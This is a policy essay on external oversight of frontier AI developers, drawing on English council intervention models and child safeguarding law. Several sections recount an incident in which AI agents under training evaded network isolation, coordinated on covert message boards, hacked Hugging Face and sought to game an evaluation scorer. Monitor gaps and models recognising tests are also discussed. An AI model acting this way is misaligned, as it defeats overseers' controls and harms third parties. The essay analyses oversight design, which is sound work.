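# External Review Bodies for High-Stakes AI Deployments: Their Design and the Powers They Need

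## What external review is and what it would examine in frontier AI

An external review body is a group outside an organisation's management that examines the organisation's decisions or systems and reports its findings to others besides management. Hospitals, police forces and banks all answer to such bodies. Governments and companies are now trying to build them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The argument for them is an old one, that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work, and National Law Review restated it in a commentary on the newest American arrangement.

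In this definition, "management" means the whole chain of command, from team leaders to the board of directors. A reviewer inside that chain is not external, however candid. A reviewer outside it who reports only to the people under review is closer to a consultant, because those people can ignore the report without anyone else seeing it. The reviewer reports findings, which are stated conclusions about what is the case and differ from recommendations about what to do.

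Decisions about high-stakes deployments need external review most. A deployment is high-stakes if failure could cause severe or hard-to-reverse harm, whether the AI system is used inside or outside the company that built it.

### How it differs from other kinds of checking

Suppose a developer wants to use a newly trained model as a coding agent inside its own research systems. The agent will plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, which will include installing software, launching jobs and reading other teams' code. Customers will not see it for months.

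The company's internal auditors would check whether engineers followed the company's own rules, for example whether they cut the agent off from the internet and whether anyone reads the alerts. These auditors may well know the systems better than any outsider could, but the company employs them, and they report only to its executives or board.

A model evaluation is a test rather than a review body, and either the developer or an outside group can run it. Evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. For the coding agent, they might test whether it can break out of an isolated computer, and whether it tries to. The result is evidence about the model, but whether the company should go ahead also depends on the agent's permissions and on who can switch it off. Some evaluations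 do cover a company's safety procedures, so evaluation and review can overlap. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. A review body that relied on evaluation scores alone would have both problems.

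A standards body might specify how strongly a developer should isolate a coding agent, or how many days a tester needs, without examining the agent itself. Someone else then has to check whether the developer met the standard.

A regulator has legal authority over the company and can punish breaches. It is also doing external review if it inspects the coding agent and sends its findings to the legislature or the public. Many external review bodies, though, have no power to give orders.

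Accident investigators begin work after the damage is done. If the agent had already wrecked another company's servers, they would reconstruct the sequence of events and establish the causes, but they would usually have had no say in the developer's decision to switch it on. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants similar investigations for AI. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the causes of the most serious cases, ideally through independent researchers.

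### Where review can attach

A reviewer could examine the coding agent at four points. Before or during training, the reviewer would look at the training tasks, what the scoring rewards, and whether the training machines can reach the internet. Before internal deployment, which means use inside the company that built the model, the reviewer would ask which credentials the agent gets and who receives alerts overnight. The third point is before public release. The fourth is while the agent is in use, when the developer has logs and incidents to show and may have changed the agent's permissions since the last review.

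Public release is the easiest of these to base a rule on, because it has a date and everyone can see it happen. The American government used it in an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order seeks a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

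Private evaluators often get less time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model and received four. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows in its disclosures, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

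A longer window would ease that problem, but it would not address harm that occurs before the window opens, as happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May and June, when the company was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, to train research models it did not intend to release. In many of these runs, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. Agents got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a service they could install software packages from. They left files there for one another and found a way to make the service send internet requests for them.

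An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The agents' activity brought Artifactory down, and the leaders who handled the security incident that followed on 5 July did not know about the improvised message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages as a side effect, and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

One of those evaluations was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

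By 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks had built a new board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a short outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on it. OpenAI had meant each agent to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. From 11 July, agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

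Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, the day agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

The two accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI stresses that agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents had already reverse-engineered the flags but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so the break-in gained them nothing. Locking up the answer key would not have removed the incentive. A reviewer would have had to examine the test itself and what happens to an agent that has no safe way to give up on an impossible task.

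### Why review at release is too narrow

A review that begins at public release would have missed nearly all of this, because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part, reproducing an exploit and copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset. But OpenAI had run the evaluations without the safeguards that surround its public products. It later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A reviewer who tests the product as customers receive it may therefore be testing a system that behaves much more safely than the one used inside the company.

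Earlier outside review would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running such monitors on these evaluations. OpenAI made this estimate about its own failure after the fact, using a system it had since improved. If the estimate is right, an internal safeguard could have prevented the attack.

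Before the evaluation started, an outside reviewer could have asked the routine question of which OpenAI monitors covered it. The reviewer might also have given the signals of late May a second reading. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

Volume is a practical objection to reviewing anything before release. The July experiments alone launched tens of thousands of agents, and no outside body could approve each run. Reviewers at the earlier points would need thresholds, such as a model's measured capability or its access to the internet. OpenAI now uses this kind of threshold internally. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. An outside body could adopt a similar threshold.

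The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents besides the July event, across all the major AI companies. Anthropic has also reported cases of agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent response so far relies on layered oversight, in which several reviewers examine the same organisation from different positions, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company commits to four layers of controls and audits.

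According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company first sets up internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment. An internal team then makes sure that the controls work and that any faults are fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. Last, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone below it and makes sure that repairs happen. The White House announced dates for these steps on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

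| Layer | Who does the work | Inside or outside the company | Date announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company's own staff | Inside | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | The company's own staff | Inside | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | An organisation that the company hires | Outside | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
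| Board committee | Directors of the company | Inside | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

One of the four layers is external. The board committee is internal, even though the Accord requires it to be independent. An independent director usually has no executive job at the company but still governs it and owes it legal duties. The committee also receives the reports and has no obligation to pass them on.

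Even the auditor meets only half of the definition. It is outside the company, but its reports go to the board committee, and National Law Review points out that nothing in the Accord requires anyone to publish them. The findings stay within the chain of command unless the company chooses to release them.

The Accord's scope is better than the audit it provides for. It covers training as well as deployment, and it specifically includes the danger that models will hack into technical systems in unintended ways, which happened in July. But the auditor's brief is only to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the July evaluations, so an auditor with that brief could have found every monitor working as intended and missed the gap. A better brief would also cover whether the company's intended safeguards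 are sufficient.

The arrangement is also voluntary. It carries no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

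The government has since become more involved, but that basic status has not changed. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October, starting 120 days of work that run to mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, with model control and accountability as one of its three subjects. Task force members met the signatories on 3 December to discuss the dates in the table. CNA reported commitments and aims, but no penalty for a company that misses them.

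### Older layers, and what they have in common

Public services have much longer experience with external review, and the British versions are especially well developed. An improvement board is a temporary body, often with an independent chair, that checks whether an organisation is fixing failures found by an inspector. In a statutory partnership, the law requires named public bodies to work together on a shared risk, such as child abuse. Parliamentary scrutiny works largely through select committees, groups of legislators who question ministers, officials, regulators and companies, and publish reports. Regulator feedback consists of the findings and demands a regulator sends to an organisation it supervises, and its follow-up on them. AI policy is also adding government-licensed private verifiers, and embedded evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its systems, records or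 staff.

All of them depend on independence, access, publication and the power to compel change. Independence means that the organisation under review cannot choose, underfund or dismiss its reviewers to get a kinder result. Access means that reviewers see the systems, records and people they need, including those the organisation would rather not show. Publication means that people outside the organisation learn what the reviewers found. The power to compel change means that someone can make the organisation fix the problems found. In frontier AI, the strongest form of this power is stop power, the authority to delay, restrict or halt a training run, an internal deployment or a public release. With stop power, someone outside the company could keep the coding agent switched off until the monitors were running.

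## Improvement boards

Most English councils whose children's services fail an inspection set up an improvement board, which usually meets about once a month. The steps before and after the board matter as much as the board does.

Local councils in England run children's social care. They protect children at risk of abuse, look after those who cannot live at home and support young people who are leaving care. Elected councillors hold political responsibility, and paid managers run the service. Ofsted, a national inspectorate, examines it. The Department for Education, a central government ministry, intervenes if the service fails.

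### From a failed inspection to exit

Until 1 April 2026, Ofsted gave each council's service a single headline grade, and a council graded "inadequate" could expect intervention. Instead of that grade, inspectors now make three judgements about practice (help and protection, children in care, and care leavers) and a fourth about the impact of leaders, according to Ofsted's *What to know about the April 2026 updates to inspection* (2026). An "inadequate" in any of the three areas of practice triggers monitoring visits and then a standard inspection. Ofsted kept a trigger because it wanted councils to receive much the same visits as before.

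The education secretary can force a council to change its service, which an inspection report alone cannot do. The secretary has several options, according to *The lead member role when children's social care services are judged to be failing*, a guide for councillors from the Local Government Association, which represents councils. The department can issue an improvement notice, a formal document without legal force. The notice sets out the problems, the improvement ministers expect, how and when they will assess it, and what may follow if the council falls short.

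For worse or longer-running failures, ministers can issue a statutory direction, a legal order to take whatever action they consider expedient. The power comes from section 497A of the Education Act 1996, which section 50 of the Children Act 2004 applies to children's social care. In extreme cases, ministers use a direction to transfer the service to another body, such as the trusts that ran children's services in Doncaster, Birmingham and Slough.

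The notice or direction also determines whether there will be a board, whether it will have an independent chair, and who must report to the department. Until the department decides on a chair, the council's own chief executive often fills the role.

The timetable starts when Ofsted publishes its report. Ofsted and the council hold a planning meeting after 30 working days, the council has 70 working days to publish its improvement plan, and the first monitoring visit comes after six months. Ofsted comments on whether the plan reflects its findings but does not approve it, so inspectors can still conclude later that the plan was poor.

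A council's exit from intervention depends on re-inspection. An older edition of the Local Government Association's guide, *What happens if your children's services are judged inadequate by Ofsted?*, put re-inspection at about two and a half years after the failed inspection. If the service had improved by at least one grade, ministers would lift the notice or direction soon afterwards. A council that had reached only "requires improvement to be good" then had up to 12 months of further supervision. If the service was still inadequate, ministers could escalate the intervention.

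In both editions, the usual life of a board is 12 to 18 months. On those figures, a typical board would close a year or more before inspectors returned to grade the service. The older edition does not explain how this fits with a notice that lasts until re-inspection. A board based on this model should stay open until re-inspection is complete.

### Who sits on a board and what information it gets

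Lancashire County Council's terms of reference for its board list 27 seats, including one for an independent chair. The council holds nine, with four for elected politicians (two from opposition parties) and five for managers, including the chief executive and the director of children's services. The other 17 members come from outside the council, including from the police, the health service, schools, charities, business, other councils and the Department for Education.

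The board meets monthly and reports to a committee of the council's cabinet, the department and the education secretary. Each member has one vote and the chair has no casting vote, though the board is supposed to decide by consensus where it can. It has no quorum requirement, so at a badly attended meeting the five managers could in theory outvote everyone else.

The Local Government Association's *Improvement Board Toolkit* (2024) contains model terms of reference for boards that oversee services for children with special educational needs and disabilities. Under these terms, the board gets monthly reports from the teams doing the work, with data from several agencies and agreed performance and risk indicators. Advisers from the department, councils and the health service help members question the figures. The council publishes the minutes on its website within two weeks, although members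 may have to keep some matters confidential.

Nearly all of this information comes from the organisations the board is checking. Monitoring visits compensate for that, because inspectors see the work for themselves.

### Three degrees of power

Section 497A covers education and children's services. If a whole council is failing, ministers use section 15 of the Local Government Act 1999 to enforce the "best value duty", a council's legal duty to keep improving how it works, with regard to economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Under either section, ministers can leave the council in charge and give it orders, or put someone else in charge.

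| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who runs the service | If managers ignore the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-statutory board | None, though an improvement notice may accompany it | The council | Ministers may hear of it and escalate |
| Board under a statutory direction | Section 497A or section 15 | The council, within the terms of the direction | The council risks breaching a legal order |
| Commissioners or another body with transferred functions | Section 497A or section 15 | The commissioners or other body, for the functions ministers transfer | The commissioners can take the decision themselves |

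The word "commissioner" has two uses here. In children's services, the department always sends one after sustained and significant failure if it needs to know whether the council can improve, and that commissioner may only assess and advise. Commissioners under section 15 often take over decisions on matters such as finance or senior appointments.

Ministers must also follow a procedure. In Slough, a town west of London, the government published evidence of failure on 25 October 2021 and announced that it was inclined to intervene. It gave the council and others until 5 November to respond, and on 1 December, 37 days after publishing the evidence, it confirmed that it would send in commissioners (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, *Intervention at Slough Borough Council*). Ministers were still using the power in October 2026, when they proposed to send commissioners to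 Bedford after an inspection there (Peters, 2026, *Rayner expected to send in commissioners to Bedford BC*).

### Liverpool

Commissioners took on powers over property, regeneration and highways at Liverpool City Council in June 2021, and ministers later extended their powers to finance and senior appointments. By March 2024 the council had regained control of finance, highways and most senior appointments, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Assurance and Improvement Board to replace Commissioners at Liverpool* (2024).

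In *LCC Commissioners 5th Report* (Cunningham, Killian and colleagues, 2024), the commissioners then recommended that a statutory improvement panel replace them, arguing that oversight should be proportionate to the support the council still needed. On 8 May 2024 the government announced that it was inclined to agree. It would use section 15 to extend the intervention to March 2025, with a statutory Assurance and Improvement Board in place of the commissioners.

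That board was never set up. The prime minister called a general election before ministers had made a final decision, and the directions expired on 9 June. The new local government minister wrote to the council's leader, confirming that the intervention had ended and welcoming a voluntary board that the council had set up in the meantime (McMahon, 2024, *Liverpool City Council*).

Mike Cunningham, the former lead commissioner, chaired the voluntary board, and the former finance commissioner joined him. According to Liverpool City Council's *Improvement and Assurance Board*, the board was to run for nine months. The council's leader sent the minister progress reports on the board's behalf in October 2024 and March 2025, each with a letter from Cunningham. In the final report, the board agreed that the council could now lead its own improvement. An internal committee took over in March 2025,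 and the minister ended his department's support that July.

Liverpool therefore went from the strongest of the three arrangements to the weakest, accidentally skipping the middle one. According to the official account, this did no harm. But the council had already recovered a good deal by then, and it wanted the board.

### Slough

Slough council has been subject to stronger powers for longer, with worse results. Ministers expanded the commissioners' intervention in September 2022. In January 2024 the commissioners reported that the pace of improvement was insufficient and inconsistent, and in April they asked for two more years. Ministers extended the intervention to 30 November 2026. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, they also made the council's interim chief executive a "managing director commissioner", so the council's most senior manager joined the team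 overseeing it.

Slough Borough Council's commissioners wrote in their sixth report that the council had "struggled to progress its recovery at speed" since 2021. By their seventh report, earlier progress had not lasted, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Minister orders external review at Slough after Commissioners suggest council is "plateauing"* (2026). The minister noted in MHCLG's *Letter to SBC Commissioners* (2026) that the commissioners no longer expected Slough to meet its best value duty by November 2026.

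In March 2026 she commissioned Dame Mary Ney to lead an external review of the intervention. Under the terms of reference in MHCLG's *Slough Borough Council* (2026), Ney was to explain why recovery had been so uneven, with attention to turnover among senior managers, political instability and money. She was also to look for risks in the intervention model and for ways that the people two ministries had sent to Slough could work together better. The review was purely advisory, and the commissioners kept their powers. The minister expected the report by May, according to MHCLG's page for the review.

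Slough's children's services have an even longer history. The Department for Education issued its first direction in October 2014 and was preparing its eighth in March 2026. The eighth replaces a commissioner with an adviser, which suggests some improvement, but it also addresses a new failure to keep in touch with young people who had left care. Inspectors found that leaders had recognised the problem months earlier but had not acted decisively, according to the Windsor Express (2026).

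Authority to make decisions does not provide the people or money to carry them out. A commissioner can order a council to recruit a permanent finance team, but good candidates may still prefer to work elsewhere.

### Whether the interventions work

The evidence is weaker than the long history suggests. In March 2026 MHCLG was still evaluating its own "stewardship" function. Most of the published assessments of Liverpool and Slough come from commissioners, ministers and the councils themselves, all of whom have a stake in the conclusions. Those documents do not compare either council with a similar one where ministers did not intervene.

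Even hard numbers are difficult to interpret. Liverpool's commissioners reported that the council was answering 87% of freedom of information requests on time, up from 53%. The 53% dates from August 2023, when the Information Commissioner, a separate regulator, formally told the council to do better. The commissioners, the regulator and the council's new leader may each have contributed to the improvement.

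Selection makes the problem worse, because ministers intervene when a council is at or near its worst, and some councils would have recovered anyway. The Local Government Association argues that councils improved where leaders accepted Ofsted's findings and committed themselves to change. That may be true, but a council whose leaders can do this was probably in better condition to begin with. Comparing Liverpool's board with Slough's commissioners has the same flaw, because Liverpool got its board only after it had started to recover.

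According to the Association, a failed inspection often makes things worse at first, as staff leave and referrals rise. An evaluation that started at this low point would overstate the benefit of the intervention, and one that ended too early would miss it. A better study would compare councils that inspectors put just below the "inadequate" line with councils just above it and follow both for several years. Even that study would be small, because about 150 councils are responsible for children's services in England and few are close to the line in any year.

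Evaluators also need to measure whether completed reforms fixed the problem. In 2023 a review by Louise Casey found the Metropolitan Police, London's police force, institutionally racist, misogynistic and homophobic. A second review, by Gillian Fairfield, later checked whether the resulting reforms had taken hold, drawing on 11 months of fieldwork that included interviews, focus groups and staff surveys. IBTimes UK's *Three Years After Sarah Everard, Met Police Still Faces the Same Cultural Failures* (2026) reported that Fairfield found real investment in vetting and professional standards, but concluded that implementation had not consistently led to lasting change. Her review did not test improvement boards and also had no comparison group, but it does show why a board should not count completed actions as repairs.

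### Managers on the board

Five of the seats on Lancashire's board belonged to managers whose work the board was checking. Such a board would probably struggle to challenge them properly, because people soften their criticism of someone they will meet again next month, and managers who supply the progress reports influence what everyone else discusses. The Association's model terms also have a board escalate problems it cannot resolve to the council's chief executive and a senior health official, even though the chief executive may be part of the problem.

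The argument for including managers is that they can act on what the board agrees, whereas a board of outsiders could only make recommendations. Under the model terms, members should have enough authority to agree actions in principle for their own organisations. If a director of children's services agrees at the meeting to move six social workers onto a backlog of cases, the work can start the next morning.

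This argument supports letting managers help plan the repairs, but not letting them decide whether the repairs have worked. In children's services they do not have the final say on that, because Ofsted re-inspects and any adviser or commissioner reports to the department.

The independence of Liverpool's board was less well protected. The board included independent advisers, councillors and senior officers, according to *Independent oversight at Liverpool City Council ends with praise for improvements*, and the council's leader submitted its reports. The chair gave the minister a second opinion in his covering letters, and people from other councils carried out a peer review. But the chair had also led the commissioners, so he was partly assessing the results of his own work.

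Including managers on an improvement board makes no sense if the leadership is the problem. In January 2024 an inquiry into South Wales Fire and Rescue Service found bullying, sexual harassment and favouritism in promotions. The Welsh Government transferred the fire authority's functions to four commissioners, and the service has since replaced its senior leadership team, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government extends scandal-hit fire service intervention* (2026). Managers should have a seat if they accept the findings and can act on them, but otherwise someone else needs to take over their decisions.

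### A board for an AI developer

An improvement board tracks the repairs a developer promises after an incident. For example, a developer might promise repairs after its coding agents escape a test environment and enter another company's servers, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

The entry trigger should be a fact the developer cannot dispute, such as an agent gaining access to an outside system without permission, or staff taking more than 24 hours to notice agents evading a restriction. An outside investigator would then publish findings, which would become the board's list. The board would have an independent chair, outside security specialists and someone from the company the agents broke into. The developer's heads of security and model training would also attend, because they control the machines and the staff.

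| Finding | Repair | Evidence for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors did not cover test runs | Monitor every run in which agents can use tools | Share of runs with a working monitor, compared with the computing cluster's own job records |
| Staff saw early signs, but nobody with authority acted | Name one person who must answer every report within a day | Response times and an anonymous staff survey |
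| Agents had no safe way to give up on impossible tasks | Remove such tasks and reward agents for reporting them | Results of new tests that include some impossible tasks |

The middle row is the easiest to neglect. Inside Housing's *Croydon Council criticised for response to 'catastrophic customer services failure' on housing* describes a similar mistake. After a television investigation exposed mould and leaks in a tower block owned by Croydon Council, outside reviewers found that the council's improvement plan lacked measurable targets and concentrated on technical surveys and better coordination. They warned that the failures could recur unless the department also changed how it treated its tenants. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to install better monitors without asking why nobody acted on the warnings.

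The developer's figures would not be enough, so outsiders should also stage harmless escapes by the agent without warning the staff on duty. The board should see how long it took someone to notice and shut the agent down.

To decide whether the board can close, a separate team could run these exercises on two visits three months apart, and staff would have to catch every escape within an hour. The numbers are illustrative, but at least one visit should involve a newer model than the one in the incident, since monitors that work on one model may miss escapes by the next. The repairs also have to last after the board leaves. Welsh ministers applied this test in July 2026, when they kept the fire service's commissioners in place because neither the commissioners nor independent academics thought the reforms would last if the service returned to local control at that point. A developer could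 face one more unannounced exercise six months after the board closes.

The whole process would have to move faster than it does for councils. OpenAI's agents took only days to replace their message board, while Ofsted's first monitoring visit comes six months after its report. By then, a frontier developer may have replaced the model in question.

A developer could set up such a board now, but it would have no inspector or legal direction behind it. Ofsted can grade a service "inadequate" and publish the reasons without the council's agreement, but auditors under the White House Accord have no duty to publish the findings that would start the process. If the repairs then stalled, the chair could not turn to a minister with powers like those in section 497A or section 15, and nobody outside the company could keep the agents switched off in the meantime.

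Liverpool's board was also voluntary, but the council had just spent three years under commissioners, and ministers could have sent the commissioners back. A developer that no longer wanted its board could close it.

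## Statutory partnerships

A statutory partnership is harder to close than a voluntary improvement board, because the law names its members and none of them can resign. The main English example is a partnership that protects children from abuse and neglect.

For each council area, the Children Act 2004 names three "safeguarding partners": the council, the chief officer of police and the integrated care board, which plans local health services. They share a duty to arrange how they will work together to identify and respond to children's needs. They can bring in other bodies, such as schools. A partner can demand information and ask a court to enforce the demand. The partners can pay into a common fund, though the Act sets no minimum contribution. They must publish their arrangements, follow them, and report publicly at least once a year on what they did and how well it worked.

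Each partner can review the work of the other two from outside their management. As a group, though, the partners are reporting on themselves. The Act therefore requires scrutiny by an independent person, but it leaves the partners to arrange this, so they can pick their own scrutineer.

Like a statutory partnership, a contract can bind its parties, but they choose to sign it and can agree to end it. A memorandum of understanding records the parties' intentions and usually has no legal force. Members of a voluntary forum can attend every meeting without sharing their information. However, a document's name is not a reliable guide to its legal force. Under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, safeguarding partners will be able to require certain agencies to draw up a "memorandum" with them about child protection teams, and all of them must then follow it.

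### Why the earlier boards fell short

Agencies that protected children in England already had a legal duty to cooperate when the government asked Alan Wood to review the system in 2016. Each area had a Local Safeguarding Children Board, which was supposed to coordinate these agencies and make sure they did their work well.

The *Wood Report* (2016) concluded that the boards were not effective enough. In its survey, 62.5% of respondents thought the boards coordinated services effectively, and 52.8% thought they ensured that the work itself was effective. The report called this level of support shockingly low. These figures are only opinions and do not show how many children the boards protected. Ofsted's inspections are better evidence. Inspectors had reviewed more than 80 boards and found that under a quarter had the features of the most effective ones, such as clear governance and members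 who challenged each other.

Wood found several causes. A board's success depended too often on the ability of its chair, and its authority did not match its responsibilities. Members were unwilling to challenge agencies that chose not to cooperate. The boards' remit had grown from abuse within families to children's wellbeing in general, which they lacked the resources to cover. Senior staff spent much of their time attending meetings and writing reports for overlapping committees.

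The boards held inquiries, called serious case reviews, after a child died or was seriously injured. Many people suspected that the real purpose of these reviews was to find someone to blame, and Wood described their lessons as "predictable, banal and repetitive".

His most important finding for designing a partnership is that the duty to cooperate had not made health services, police and councils collaborate effectively. He wanted a more precise law, with a chief officer in each of the three who had the responsibility and authority to make the collaboration work.

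### What replaced them

The Children and Social Work Act 2017 replaced the boards with the three safeguarding partners, and areas switched over in 2018 and 2019. The Act also created a national body, the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, to deal with the most serious cases.

A case counts as serious if a council or other responsible body knows or suspects abuse or neglect and the child has died or suffered serious harm. The council must notify the panel of any such case. When the system began, government guidance gave councils five working days to do this and the partners 15 working days to complete a first "rapid review". The partners can then commission a fuller local review if the case holds lessons for their area. The panel can arrange its own review of a case that is complex or of national importance, and it can ask a court to enforce its requests for information.

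The panel provides a second opinion from outside the local partnership. This matters because the partners normally appoint the reviewer for a local case, and that reviewer may have to criticise them. But the panel can only recommend improvements in its reports, so someone else has to carry them out.

Later reviews found some of the old problems in the new system. Wood (2021) saw improvement in a follow-up review but thought implementation was still at a very early stage. According to Community Care, a magazine for social workers, he found that funding problems, weak government support and police representatives who were not senior enough were holding the partnerships back. In 2022 the national panel reviewed the murders of two young children, Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson. It found that information sharing was poor and that professionals had not taken relatives' concerns seriously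 enough. It recommended specialist child protection teams with staff from several agencies.

The 2026 Act adopts that idea. Each area will need at least one team that includes a social worker, a health professional, a police representative with child protection experience and someone with experience in education. The team will help the council investigate cases of children at risk of significant harm. The Act also strengthens the role of childcare and education bodies in the partnerships. As of 1 September 2026, both changes were in force only for limited purposes.

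### The duty to share information

Another part of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 took effect on 30 September 2026. It requires an organisation covered by the Act to disclose information it considers relevant to a child's safety or welfare to another such organisation if it thinks this may help the recipient protect the child. The same test applies when the other organisation asks for the information. The only general exception is when the holder thinks disclosing the information would harm the child more than withholding it would.

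The duty covers schools, councils, police and health services, as well as contractors such as family doctors, according to Mondaq's *What Education Providers Need To Know*. They can disclose information without a parent's consent and without waiting until a child is at risk of significant harm. A disclosure under the duty does not breach any obligation of confidence, but it must still comply with the restrictions in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's surveillance law.

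The section sets no deadline or penalty. It also relies on the holder's judgement at every step, so an organisation that carelessly decided a report was irrelevant could argue that it never had a duty to share it.

### Whether a legal duty is justified

The argument for a legal duty to share information assumes that information about a risk is scattered among several organisations, that none of them can see the whole risk from its own records, and that they will not share voluntarily when sharing is against their interests. If all this is true, the law should make them share.

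In child protection, information is often scattered. A teacher may see bruises while a doctor records missed appointments and the police know about a violent adult in the home. Information about the Hugging Face incident was scattered in a somewhat similar way. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack, while the developer had records of the attackers.

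However, the warning signs in late May were all inside OpenAI, and a partnership cannot circulate a warning that has not reached the company's own leaders. The first premise is weaker for AI than for child protection, because a developer may hold most of the relevant information itself, at least until its agents reach someone else's systems.

Combining scattered information does not always make the risk clearer. Mondaq explains that information that looks inconclusive alone may become significant alongside another agency's records, but recipients also have to sort through what they receive. Local Government Lawyer reports that when the government consulted on guidance for the new duty, directors of children's services asked for more clarity on how to tell fact from opinion in the concerns that reach them. A duty to share information needs people with the time and skill to interpret it, which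 is a good reason to create the specialist teams as well.

The evidence that voluntary sharing fails is mixed. In children's services, much of the trouble seems to have been uncertainty about the law. The Department for Education described long-standing confusion over consent, confidentiality, data protection and the thresholds for intervention. Clear legal permission would have removed some of that confusion without a duty to share. A duty goes further because it gives a school a specific legal basis for processing the data, as Mondaq's *The New Information Sharing Duty* explains, and because a cautious manager can no longer treat withholding information as the safe choice.

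AI developers have stronger reasons to keep quiet, since a report of misbehaving agents could delay a release, help a competitor or be used in a lawsuit. Still, they have voluntarily shared a good deal with government testers. The premise that developers will withhold information is more convincing for incidents, where the company has something to lose, than for tests that help it fix a product.

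Advocates also assume that a legal duty will make people share information, a premise they can easily forget to state. Wood's 2016 review is evidence against it, at least for a general duty to cooperate. The new, more specific duty may do better, but it began only in September and has no track record yet.

A related objection is that a shared duty lets each member leave the work to the others. If three organisations are responsible for a child, each may assume that another has visited the home. The Children's Commissioner's *The Children's Wellbeing and School Act passes into law* describes children who fall into gaps and "for whom nobody takes responsibility", even though English agencies have had joint duties for two decades. Junior police representatives are another sign of the problem, because a chief officer who saw the partnership as his own job would presumably send someone who could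 make decisions.

The objection is right about vague joint duties, but the law can give each task to one organisation. The 2026 duty does this by binding whoever holds the information, and the new teams need a person from each service. An AI law could go further and name the officer who must report. It should also define the events that trigger a report, so that a company cannot avoid reporting an escape by deciding it was unimportant.

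### The CAISI and UK AISI agreements

The closest existing arrangements in frontier AI are voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that tests AI models, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart. CAISI's predecessor signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

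*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the newer agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

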